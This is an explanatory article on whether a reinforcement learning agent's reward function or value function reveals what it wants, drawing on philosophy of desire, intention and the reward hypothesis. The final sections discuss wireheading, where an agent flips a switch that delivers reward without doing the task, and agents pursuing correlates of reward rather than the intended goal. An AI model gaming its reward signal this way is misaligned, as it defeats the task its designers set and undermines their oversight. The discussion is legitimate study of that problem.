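# Reward functions and value functions as evidence of what a reinforcement learning agent wants

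## What are reward functions and value functions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and the step is scored with a number called the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that tend to lead to a high total reward, without anyone showing it the right action. Researchers have trained programs to play backgammon and Go this way, and they now use the same methods on language models.

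In reinforcement learning, the reward function assigns a number to each step, and a value function gives the amount of reward an agent can expect from a given situation onwards. Because "reward" and "value" are ordinary words for talking about motivation, it is easy to read either function as a list of what the agent wants. Whether that reading is right depends largely on what the two functions are and what an agent does with them. Philosophers of mind have drawn on reinforcement learning in their theories of desire, and writers on criminal intent have asked whether a reinforcement learning agent can mean to do harm.

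### States, actions and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. One step later it receives a reward r and enters a new state s′. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

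For example, a robot might stand in front of a closed door with coffee on the other side. In this state, S, it can press a button or wait. Pressing the button opens the door and sounds a buzzer, which puts the robot in state D. Waiting changes nothing. From D, the robot's next step takes it to the coffee, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one complete run of the task). All other steps give a reward of 0.

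The reward function for this task is short:

r(s, a, s′) = 1 if the step from s to s′ reaches the coffee, and 0 otherwise.

The reward function covers every possible step, including steps the robot never takes. The reward signal is the number delivered at one step, so a run in which the robot presses at once produces the signals 0 and 1. The coffee is not a reward in this technical sense. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that psychologists use "reward" for objects and events that make an animal return for more, whereas in reinforcement learning the word refers to an abstract signal whose source is irrelevant to the algorithm.

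Researchers differ somewhat on where the reward comes from. In the standard diagram it comes from the environment, which includes whatever the agent cannot change at will, and so may include a robot's own motors and battery. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external and an internal part, and they put the source of an animal's reward signals in the internal part. Murphy's book-length overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), opens with a diagram in which the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with a goal. The mathematics is the same either way, but the choice may matter philosophically, because a number that the robot computes from its own goal looks more like something the robot cares about than a number it receives from outside.

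In engineering, a person usually writes the reward function. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas describes the reward as the researcher's way of telling an artificial agent what to achieve. Animals have no such designer, and Haas treats the origin of their rewards as an open problem.

### From reward to value

What training favours is a high total of reward over time, and not a high reward at the next step. The total from a given step onwards is the return:

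G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. As Murphy explains, it keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no fixed end, and it favours getting rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

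The robot's discount factor is 0.9. If it starts in D, its return is 1, because the coffee is one step away and the first reward is not discounted. If it starts in S and presses the button, its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

In most tasks chance plays a part, so that one state can lead to many different returns. The value function averages over them:

V(s) = the expected value of G, starting in s and following policy π.

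For a robot that always presses the button, V(D) = 1 and V(S) = 0.9. The state after the coffee has value 0, since no reward follows it. Reward and value can therefore differ. Pressing the button gives no reward, but it leads to a state of value 1. In a similar example from Haas, grinding coffee beans is almost certainly not rewarding in itself, but it has expected value as a necessary step towards the cup.

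The value of a state depends on the policy π that the agent follows. If the robot always waited, V(S) would be 0. If it tossed a fair coin at every step to decide between pressing and waiting, V(S) would be about 0.82. The reward function, the door and the coffee are the same in all of these cases. Besides the policy and the rewards, a value function depends on how the environment responds and on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0, the closed door has a value of 0 under any policy, while the open door still has a value of 1.

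To compare actions one needs a slightly finer quantity, the action value:

Q(s, a) = the expected value of G, starting in s, taking action a, and following π afterwards.

For the robot that always presses, Q(S, press) = 0.9. Waiting once and then pressing delays the coffee by a step, so Q(S, wait) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The advantage of an action is its action value minus the value of the state. Pressing has an advantage of 0 here because the policy always presses, and waiting has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09.

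Values of neighbouring states constrain one another. The value of a state must equal the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

V(s) = the expected value of r + γV(s′).

This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the robot in S it reads 0.9 = 0 + 0.9 × 1.

### How value moves back from the coffee to the door

No one gives the robot these values at the start. It has to estimate them from experience, and a common method uses violations of the Bellman equation as a guide. After each step the agent computes the prediction error, which the technical literature calls the temporal-difference error:

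δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

A positive error means that the step went better than the old estimate implied, and a negative error means that it went worse. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ,

where α is the learning rate. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a short handbook article, gives this as the most basic rule of its family. Haas explains the idea with weather forecasts. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday at 60%. One could wait until Saturday to correct Monday's forecast. The temporal-difference method lowers it on Tuesday, using one prediction to correct another.

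The robot starts with both estimates at zero and a learning rate of 0.5, and it presses the button in each of its first two episodes.

| Episode | Step | Reward | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S to D | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | V(S) = 0 |
| 1 | D to coffee | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1 | V(D) = 0.5 |
| 2 | S to D | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | V(S) = 0.225 |
| 2 | D to coffee | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | V(D) = 0.75 |

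In the first episode, opening the door doesn't change the estimates, because the robot has not yet reached the coffee from there. Reaching the coffee then raises the estimate for D. In the second episode, the open door and its buzzer produce a positive prediction error even though the reward at that step is still 0, because value has moved back one step, from the coffee to the door. After ten episodes, the estimates are about 0.89 for S and 0.999 for D, and the prediction errors are almost 0.

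The learned value function is an estimate of the value function in the strict sense, which assigns 0.9 to S as long as the robot's policy is to press. The learned estimate for S was 0 after one episode and 0.225 after two. Barto notes that the simple rule converges on the correct values under certain conditions, but practical systems often don't meet those conditions.

A value function can be stored as a table with one entry per state for a robot with two states, but backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table. Engineers then use a neural network instead. The network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes a description of a state as input and produces an estimate of that state's value. Each update changes the weights, which changes the estimates for many states at once, including states the agent has never visited. The accuracy of those estimates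 depends on how well the network generalises.

### Actors, critics and models

So far the robot has estimated values without using them. One way to put them to use is the actor-critic design. The actor is the part of the agent that holds the policy and chooses actions. The critic is the part that estimates value. After each step the critic's evaluation reaches the actor: an action that turned out better than the estimate becomes more probable in that state, and one that turned out worse becomes less probable. (Singh and colleagues warn that "critic" can also mean the source of the reward signal itself; here it always means the part that estimates value.)

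In the robot's first episode, pressing the button produces an error of 0, so the actor's behavior at the closed door doesn't change. In the second episode, the error at the same point is 0.45, which makes the actor more likely to press the button. That error comes from the critic's estimate for D, not from a reward at that step. Value functions are useful when rewards are rare because the critic can evaluate an action long before the coffee arrives.

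Not all agents have both a separate policy and an estimate of value. In Q-learning, a widely used method, the agent estimates action values and keeps no separate policy. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally chooses at random to discover alternatives. Murphy lists REINFORCE as a method that learns only a policy, by making actions more or less probable according to the actual returns that follow them. A value function can be calculated for that policy, but the agent itself contains no estimate of value to inspect.

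A model-based agent compares possible courses of action using a model of the environment, which gives the probable next state and reward for each action. It could work out that pressing the button opens the door, and that the open door gives access to the coffee. A model-free agent has no such model. If it has learned the action values 0.9 for pressing and 0.81 for waiting, it presses because 0.9 is larger, and nothing in it represents the fact that a door will open. Barto observes that an agent that stores only state values could not make even this choice without a model, because it would have to know which state each action leads to before it could compare the actions.

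The boundary between the two kinds of agent is not always clear. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field struggles to define either kind precisely because it has studied environments more closely than agents. Some designs also mix the two. For example, an agent may use a model to generate practice runs during training, then choose its actions without it.

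### Training and deployment

During training, reward signals and prediction errors change the agent. Engineers usually then stop training, fix the weights and put the agent to use, which is called deployment. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, describe how a typical deployed agent acts as a kind of lookup, in which the fixed policy takes in the state and returns an action without reflection. Stopping learning at deployment is only a convention. Abel and colleagues criticise the habit of treating learning as a search that ends once the agent has a solution, and they urge more work on agents that never stop adapting.

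Once the weights are fixed, however, the two functions may have very different roles from those they had during training. An engineer could stop computing reward for the robot with an actor and a critic, and it would go on pressing the button exactly as before. The engineer could delete the critic as well, since the actor alone chooses actions. If the coffee machine broke down, the robot would still walk through the door each morning, because prediction errors could no longer change its policy. A Q-learning robot, by contrast, uses its value estimates to choose actions, so it couldn't act without them. A model-based robot that plans each time it chooses an action also needs some way to score the futures it compares, whether by predicted reward or by estimated value.

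Researchers still connect reward with purpose. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026), a technical paper on making training less sensitive to noise, introduces the reward function in the standard way, as what "represents the task to be solved". Ashton and Franklin go further and hold that reinforcement learning agents have aims or desires because they necessarily have a reward function. But one party can set a task for another, and the robot at the door may no longer receive any reward. The value function seems closer to the robot's conduct. Singh and colleagues write that it gives direction to an agent's preferred behaviour, since the agent's decisions lead towards states of higher value. It is only a forecast of reward, though, and some agents do without one. The reward function defines the task, and the value function guides the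 robot's choices or trains the part that makes them. Which of the two, if either, is evidence of what the robot wants?

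## What counts as a desire, an aim or an intention?

Whether the robot wants coffee depends on what wanting is, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, likes the thought of tea, dislikes being without it, and keeps thinking about it. Most theories take one such effect as the essence of desire and hold that the others usually accompany it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, names action, pleasure, and learning driven by reward as the three main candidates.

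Nora shows all the effects at once, so it hardly matters in her case which theory is right. In a reinforcement learning agent, the policy, the prediction error and the reward function each account for only some of these effects, so two theories that agree about Nora can disagree about the robot.

### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. In its simplest version, to desire a state of affairs, such as the robot's having coffee, is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A disposition need not show itself at every moment, so Nora can want tea while she is asleep. The theory draws its support from the fact that we usually find out what people want by watching what they try to get. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe called trying to get "the primitive sign of wanting".

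On the simple theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. In a learning agent, that disposition is the policy. If a robot always presses a button that brings it coffee and also sounds a buzzer, the theory implies that it desires the sound of the buzzer as well as the coffee. The theory also implies that someone who stutters wants to stutter, which is false. Many action theorists, including Michael Smith, therefore add belief to the definition. They hold that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring about p.

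The added clause affects whether the robot counts as having a desire. Suppose an engineer disconnects the button and installs a lever that opens the door. A model-based robot whose model includes the lever would pull the lever. A model-free robot with a fixed policy would keep pressing the disconnected button, because nothing in it resembles a belief about what the button does. On the more careful theory, only the first robot has a desire for coffee, even though the two may have behaved identically before the change.

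A disposition to act may not be enough for desire, even when combined with belief. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition and may know how radios work, but it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. An action theorist can consistently reply that he has an odd desire, but this gives up much of what made the word "desire" worth using. The robot with a fixed policy is in Radioman's position, since it presses the button each morning and nothing else in it depends on whether the coffee arrives.

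### Desire as a disposition to feel

Radioman seems to have no feelings about radios. On pleasure-based theories, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in p seeming true and displeasure in p seeming false. Galen Strawson supports this view with a thought experiment that Tan also discusses in *Can machines have desires?*. Strawson imagines creatures called Weather Watchers, who cannot move but feel hope when the sun shines and despair when it is cloudy. If they want sunshine, as seems natural to say, then desire cannot be a disposition to act.

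*What desire is* (Sinhababu, 2005) holds that desire requires both motivation and feeling. On this analysis, someone who desires an outcome will do what she believes can bring it about, and her feelings will also respond to how likely it seems. For example, she may be pleased when it starts to seem more likely, or displeased when it starts to seem less likely.

The nearest thing to this in a learning agent is the prediction error. Suppose the trained robot walks through the open door and finds that someone has taken the coffee away, which ends the episode. The value of its situation drops from 1 to 0 and no reward arrives, so the prediction error is −1. The drop resembles the displeasure Sinhababu describes at a fall in probability. Work on animals gives the comparison some support. According to Pober, Schroeder holds that changes in the reward a brain expects show up as changes in pleasure.

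However, valence is far from an exact match for the prediction error. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) reviews research on valence, the pleasant or unpleasant component that emotions, moods and felt desires have in common. In Carruthers's account, an outcome produces some amount of valence, and an error signal follows if the amount is higher or lower than expected. Valence is then closer to the reward, or to the value of the outcome, than to the error, which is a comparison made afterwards. Once the robot has learned its task, a cup of coffee that arrives as usual produces an error of 0. People still enjoy coffee that they fully expected, which also suggests that valence is not the error.

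Pleasure-based theories may also get the order of explanation wrong. If getting what one wants causes pleasure, the desire has to be something other than that pleasure. Carruthers notes in a later piece, *Pleasure and Desire*, that most philosophers go further and define pleasures as experiences one wants to have or continue. Explaining desire in terms of pleasure would then be circular. Carruthers himself rejects this definition and holds that pleasures carry information about what is good or bad for the organism.

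Tan cites experimental evidence against the theory. In a 1991 study, Lamb and colleagues offered morphine to hospitalised people with a heroin addiction, who had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes to get it. They completed the presses for a dose of 3.75 milligrams, which subjects in a separate study rated as worthless, but not for salt water. Tan concludes that the dose was a reward to them although it gave them no pleasure. The study is good evidence that people will work hard for something they don't enjoy, but weaker evidence that they desired it, because the lever presses indicate desire only if we already assume that action is a sign of desire.

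### Desire as what drives learning

A third group of philosophers looks for desire in the way a creature learns. Their approach builds on Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988), which holds that behaviour counts as action only if learning has put an internal state in control of it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlates with the presence of red pellets. Because of that correlation, and because the pellets taste good, the state comes to cause pecking. For Dretske, desires determine which outcomes have this effect on behaviour.

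Schroeder turned the idea into a full theory in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire*. They hold that to desire p is to constitute p as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning. In one of their examples, a novice dancer named Juan takes a step back as his partner approaches. She smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to take the same step next time. If the smile triggered that signal, Juan desired the smile, or perhaps the approval behind it.

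Arpaly and Schroeder model their argument on the way chemists found out what water is. They start with the familiar effects of desire, look for their cause, and identify desire with that cause. In humans and other mammals, they find it in the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and affects movement, pleasure and attention as well as learning. Patients with severe Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-releasing cells, can lose all voluntary movement. On this view, action and pleasure, which other theorists treat as central to desire, are ordinary effects that a creature with desires could lack. Pober cautions that neuroscientists dispute whether the structures Schroeder names compute reward. Tan replaces the brain chemistry with a functional description, on which any system that produces the right sort of learning signal, including an actor-critic program, can have desires.

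On Schroeder's theory, a learning agent's desires correspond to its reward function rather than its reward signal, because a desire can last through a night's sleep but a signal lasts only a moment. Schroeder identifies a desire that p with a standing arrangement in which a representation of p, if it occurred, would contribute to a learning signal. For a robot that gets a reward of 1 for reaching the coffee, that arrangement is the rule that gives the reward, provided that the robot itself represents the coffee and uses the representation in learning.

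Many philosophers find the theory's consequences hard to accept. A creature could want sunny days as long as sunshine drove its learning, even if it didn't enjoy them, didn't mind clouds and had no inclination to do anything about the weather. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that common sense doesn't settle what desire is, just as it didn't settle what water is. The theory also implies, equally strangely, that a robot would lose its desire for coffee if an engineer fixed its policy and removed its reward function, even though it would still fetch coffee every morning.

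The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire* also questions the inference from evidence about the brain to conclusions about desire. Perhaps every desire needs the dopamine system to produce action, but some desires arise elsewhere, for instance from a judgement about what would be best. The evidence from Parkinson's disease fits this possibility just as well.

Pober accepts the general approach but disagrees about which part of the reward system to choose. In one of his examples, Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult, Homer buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. In another, Marge expects to hate frog legs, but she tries some out of politeness and loves them. If desire depends on what turns out to be rewarding, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want the bar. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that each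 desired a certain taste and had a false belief about which food would provide it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar, and that Marge came to want frog legs only after tasting them. He therefore identifies desires with states of the brain's system for predicting reward, which makes the learned value function the closest counterpart in a machine.

Pober's main argument is that a desire has to be at work before one gets the thing desired, since it explains the effort to get it, whereas the brain's response to received reward comes afterwards. He cites an experiment by Schultz and colleagues in which monkeys could earn apple juice by pressing the correct lever when a light came on. Early in training, the monkeys' dopamine response came with the juice, but later it came with the light, before they had acted.

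Arpaly and Schroeder considered treating value estimates as desires but rejected the idea, because a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ in what the agent should do with them. Someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny should give up the belief if it rains, while someone who wants a sunny day and owns a weather machine should use the machine. This answer supports treating value estimates as desires only if the agent does more with them than correct them. A Q-learning agent does, because it uses them to choose actions.

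Other philosophers reach something like the value function without relying on dopamine. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire p is for p to appear good. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) argues from reinforcement learning that minds represent states of affairs as better or worse, in addition to representing the facts. Rats are a standard difficulty for theories based on goodness, because they want to get away from cats but presumably have no concept of the good. Carruthers's account of valence may avoid this difficulty, because he treats valence as a representation of value that requires no concepts, so even snails can have it.

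### Desire as the best explanation of behaviour

Daniel Dennett criticised Dretske's requirement of learning because, as Butlin reports, he saw no reason why evolution or design could not play the same role. The criticism fits Dennett's own view that a system's desires depend on how its behaviour can best be predicted, not on its history or inner workings. To take what he calls the intentional stance is to treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. For Dennett, having those beliefs and desires is just a matter of behaving in ways that this method predicts reliably and simpler methods predict less well.

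The best argument for this theory is that the method works well. People who know nothing about a chess program's code can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. We predict our friends' behavior in the same way, usually knowing just as little about their inner workings. On this theory, no particular component of a learning agent is the desire. If we assume that the robot wants coffee and believes that the button opens the door, we will correctly predict that it presses the button. As long as the button stays connected, the prediction is the same whether the robot has a critic, a table of action values or a fixed policy.

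Critics object that too many things would then count as having desires. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett considers a thermostat. One can say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, or that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. The second description covers everything the first does without mentioning a goal, and Bennett concludes that the first is false. He accepts explanations in terms of goals only where they unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. By this standard there is little reason to attribute a goal to the robot, since "it presses the button whenever it is at the closed door" accounts for all that it does there. The case would be much stronger for a robot that reached coffee by levers, ramps and unfamiliar corridors. Dennett is more willing to attribute desires to thermostats, and treats the difference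 between them and us as one of degree.

The theory also leaves open which desire the robot has. It might want coffee, or the sound of the buzzer followed by coffee, or the reward signal that comes with the coffee. As long as these always occur together, all three assumptions predict the same behaviour. To find out which assumption predicts best, one would have to silence the buzzer or cut off the reward.

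### Whether desire requires consciousness

Most of these theories don't require consciousness. Pettit (1998) writes in *Desire* that, on action-based theories, what matters is the job desire does together with belief, and no particular feeling is needed. Tan states that the reward theory presupposes neither consciousness nor the ability to move. Dennett's method relies on behaviour that anyone can observe.

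Pleasure-based theorists disagree about the role of consciousness. Strawson thinks that a state cannot be a desire for anything, or a belief about anything, unless its owner is conscious. Carruthers argues that valence need not be conscious, because stimuli people are unaware of can change what they like, and because the valence of an unconscious state can help make that state conscious. If Strawson is right, information about the robot's reward function or value function could not show that it wants coffee unless we also knew that it was conscious.

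### Aims and the dentist's patient

An aim is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. A person can desire something without aiming at it, for instance by wanting a sunny weekend and doing nothing about it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) uses an example from legal writing, a patient who has a bad tooth pulled, to show that people can also aim at things they don't find desirable.

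When a patient has a tooth pulled to cure a toothache, the cure is the aim and the extraction is a means to it. The pain of the extraction is a side effect, because it contributes nothing to the cure and the patient would gladly avoid it. Anthony Kenny and R. A. Duff have proposed, roughly, that an outcome is an aim if the agent would have failed without it, and a patient who felt no pain during the extraction would not have failed at anything.

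English courts have drawn similar distinctions. In *R v Mohan* (1976), the judge described intent as a decision to bring something about so far as one can, whether or not one desires it. In an earlier case, the court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing it. English law can also treat a side effect as intended if the person knows it is virtually certain. Ashton's example is a man who blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die.

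On an action-based theory, the patient desires the extraction because he does what he believes will get the tooth out, but on a pleasure-based theory he may not, if the thought of it fills him with dread. For Arpaly and Schroeder, wanting something as a means is only a combination of an intrinsic desire (wanting something for its own sake) and a belief about how to satisfy it. The patient has both. The model-free robot gives the open door a value of 1 but has no belief that the door leads to coffee, so it doesn't want the door open as a means in their sense.

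The robot is in the patient's position if pressing the buzzer gives it a reward of −0.2. For a robot that always presses, the value of the closed door is then −0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7. Waiting once before pressing has a value of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so pressing immediately is still better. Pressing therefore has a positive value despite its negative reward. Neither number alone identifies the robot's aim, which depends on what pressing leads to.

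Butlin thinks this sensitivity to later results is what gives a system goals. He compares reinforcement learning agents with AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories from labelled examples. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, because it learned to answer "panda" when in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas. Butlin denies that it has a goal, because its answers don't affect which picture comes next and it never learned to give one answer for the sake of a later one. The robot, however, learned to press a button that earns nothing in itself because pressing it leads to reward. It would not have learned this with a discount factor of 0. Butlin's standard is low, and he intends it for the most basic kind of agency. A system must have learned from the consequences of what it does, but it doesn't have to think about them.

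### Intentions and plans

An intention joins an aim to an action chosen to achieve it, and on many accounts it involves more. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that it also involves commitment. A desire is one influence among others on what a person will do, whereas an intention normally settles the question. Suppose that Nora wants to go out for tea at four and also wants to spend the whole afternoon working. She can rationally want both, but she can't rationally intend both if she knows that they conflict. Once she has decided on tea, she stops weighing the two, works out which bus to take, and turns down a meeting at four. Her intention is part of a plan, which she fills in as she goes and which rules out options that don't fit. Carruthers draws a related distinction between the pleasant and unpleasant feelings that influence a decision and the resulting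 intention, which moves the person to act.

The dentist's patient shows why commitment is useful. He makes the appointment on Monday, when his tooth hurts. By Thursday the tooth has stopped hurting, and his strongest desire may be to stay at home. If he decided again each day based on what he wanted most, he might never go. Because he intends to go, he goes unless he learns of a reason to reconsider.

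The robot with a fixed policy settles nothing in advance, so it has nothing like the appointment. Some critics conclude that such an agent cannot have intentions, even if it reliably gets its coffee. A model-based robot comes closer to having an intention if it plans at the closed door to press the button and then walk through, and closer still if it keeps to that plan.

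## Is the reward function what the agent wants?

The reward function is the part of a reinforcement learning system that looks most like a list of wants. It assigns higher numbers to some outcomes than to others, and training shifts the agent's behaviour towards outcomes with higher numbers. The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes such an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted by Abel and colleagues). If this is literally true, anyone who can read the reward function knows what the agent wants.

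### The reward hypothesis

Sutton has also made a broader claim, called the reward hypothesis, that having any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received at each step. Even a goal with several parts, such as driving a taxi quickly but safely, would then be represented by one reward per step.

Whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. An example of a history is seeing a closed door, pressing a button, seeing the door open and walking through. The preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that some reward function and discount reproduce the preferences if and only if the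 preferences meet five conditions.

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Given any two options, the agent must prefer one or find them equally good (completeness). If it prefers coffee to tea and tea to juice, it must prefer coffee to juice (transitivity), and it must find some gamble between coffee and juice exactly as good as tea (continuity). If it prefers coffee to tea, it must also prefer a coin toss between coffee and juice to a coin toss between tea and juice (independence). One can then assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility.

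A utility in this sense belongs to a whole history, while a reward belongs to one step. The fifth condition closes the gap. Suppose that one adds the same first step to two different histories. The step may shrink the difference in utility between them, but the factor by which it does so must depend only on the step. If waiting reduces the difference between coffee and no coffee from 1 to 0.9, it must reduce every other difference by a tenth as well. Under the five conditions, the utility of a step t followed by a history h takes a familiar form:

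u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The preferences then determine the reward r completely, apart from its scale.

Some understandable goals fail the conditions. For example, a designer might want a robot to pass through two rooms, each with a left door and a right door, using one of each in either order. No reward that depends only on the latest step can express this goal. Left-right and right-left would both have to earn more than left-left and right-right, but the two pairs have the same combined total because they contain the same four rewards. This example is adapted from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The designer can fix the problem by adding a record of the first door to the state. It is harder to fix a failure of completeness, the condition that any two outcomes can be compared. Abel and colleagues point out that some people consider happiness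 and justice impossible to compare, but any reward function implies a comparison between them.

Even if a goal meets the conditions, whose goal it is remains open. Bowling and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the preferences are the agent's own, and the agent could compute the reward from what it observes. In the second, the preferences belong to a designer, who sends the agent a number and may observe things the agent can't. Their result holds in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which case we are in. The result also starts with someone's preferences and shows that a suitable reward function exists, but inferring the robot's preferences from its reward function requires already assuming that the preferences are the robot's.

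In engineering, the reward function usually expresses what the designer wants. Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob. Alice uses the reward function to express the task to Bob. It may also include "bread crumbs", extra rewards that help Bob learn but are not part of what Alice wants done.

### The argument from learning

The learning-based theory of desire offers a better argument that the reward function reveals what the agent itself wants. On this theory, a creature wants whatever drives its learning in the right way. An actor-critic robot seems to fit the theory well, since the reward for its first coffee changes both the critic's estimate and the actor's behaviour.

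By the second episode, however, the opening of the door also produces a prediction error, and so drives learning without any reward. A defender of the theory can still deny that the robot wants the door open for its own sake, because the door's effect on learning depends on the coffee's. The door would have produced no error if the engineer had never rewarded the coffee, whereas the coffee would still have produced one if the critic had been stuck at 0. So the theory, like the reward function, picks out the coffee as what the robot wants for its own sake.

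What the reward function refers to can still differ from what the agent wants. On Schroeder's version of the theory, the robot must represent the thing it wants. Suppose the engineer computes the reward from a sensor inside the coffee machine, and the robot's camera can't distinguish coffee from hot water. The reward function then refers to coffee, but nothing in the robot does. At most, the robot wants a steaming cup. So even on the theory of desire that gives the reward function the largest role, inferring the agent's desires from that function requires knowing what the agent can perceive.

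### Reward arrives after the choice

The best-known argument against the idea that trained agents want reward is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. It focuses on policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly. Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens whatever computation was running at the time, such as recognising trash or moving the arm towards the can. The robot was probably not thinking about the button, so the update doesn't strengthen thoughts about it.

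Suppose the robot later learns that pressing the button causes updates. On Turner's account, the robot would still have no reason to press it, because nothing in its training has made it care about updates. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" implies something pleasant that the recipient would want. It seems much less obvious that an agent would want its cognition updated.

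Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not select agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the goal in training is also the only red object, agents that pursue red objects do as well as agents that pursue reward. In the coffee robot's training, the coffee and the signal of 1 always come together, so a robot that wanted either would earn the same total. This is a good reason not to infer a desire for reward from high reward, but it gives no reason to expect that the agent will want something else. For that, Turner relies on his guess about which computations are at work during training. Later experiments have tested what agents pursue when two goals that coincided in training are separated.

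Turner also grants exceptions. One is value iteration, which passes reward back through every state of a known environment until the values stop changing. If taking a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an agent following the resulting policy would travel there and take it. Turner thinks real agents don't behave this way because they never explore most of what they could do. He also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising expected reward, would pursue the reward signal itself. He had not yet analysed language models, which may have learned about reward from text before anyone trains them with it.

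In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk from May 2026, the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers a simple neural network in model-free training. The network takes an input and produces an output in a single pass. The reward arrives and changes the weights only afterwards, so it makes no difference to how the network processed that input. Butlin therefore denies that the network experiences the input as good or bad. The timing also matters for desire, for the reason Pober gave about the brain's response to reward. The reward for this morning's coffee comes too late to explain why the robot pressed the button this morning.

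Although the reward signal comes after the robot presses the button, the reward function was in place all along, and earlier signals explain why the robot presses the button now. But an explanation of how someone came to do something need not tell us what she wants. A girl may practise the piano because her teacher praises her, and still be playing thirty years later, when the teacher is dead. The praise explains how she came to play, but she may now want the music or other people's admiration, or she may simply be in the habit.

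A second, stronger reply is that some agents use reward, or a prediction of it, to choose their actions. Butlin mentions algorithm distillation, in which a network's input includes a record of past observations, actions and rewards. A low reward can change the network's next action without changing its weights. Model-based agents that compare plans by predicted reward are another example.

Even then, it matters exactly what the agent predicts. Suppose a new switch next to the closed door sends the robot a signal of 1 and ends the episode without coffee. A robot that plans by predicting the signal assigns 1 to the switch and 0.9 to the button, so it flips the switch. Researchers call this wireheading. A robot that instead scores imagined futures by the engineer's original rule, 1 for reaching the coffee and 0 otherwise, would assign 0 to the switch and press the button. Before the switch appeared,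 the two robots behaved the same way and received the same rewards, even though the first wanted the signal and the second wanted the coffee.

A model-free robot that had never tried the switch would ignore it. If it happened to flip the switch during training, it would become more likely to do so again. Turner accepts this and advises keeping such switches away from an agent until it can foresee how they would affect it.

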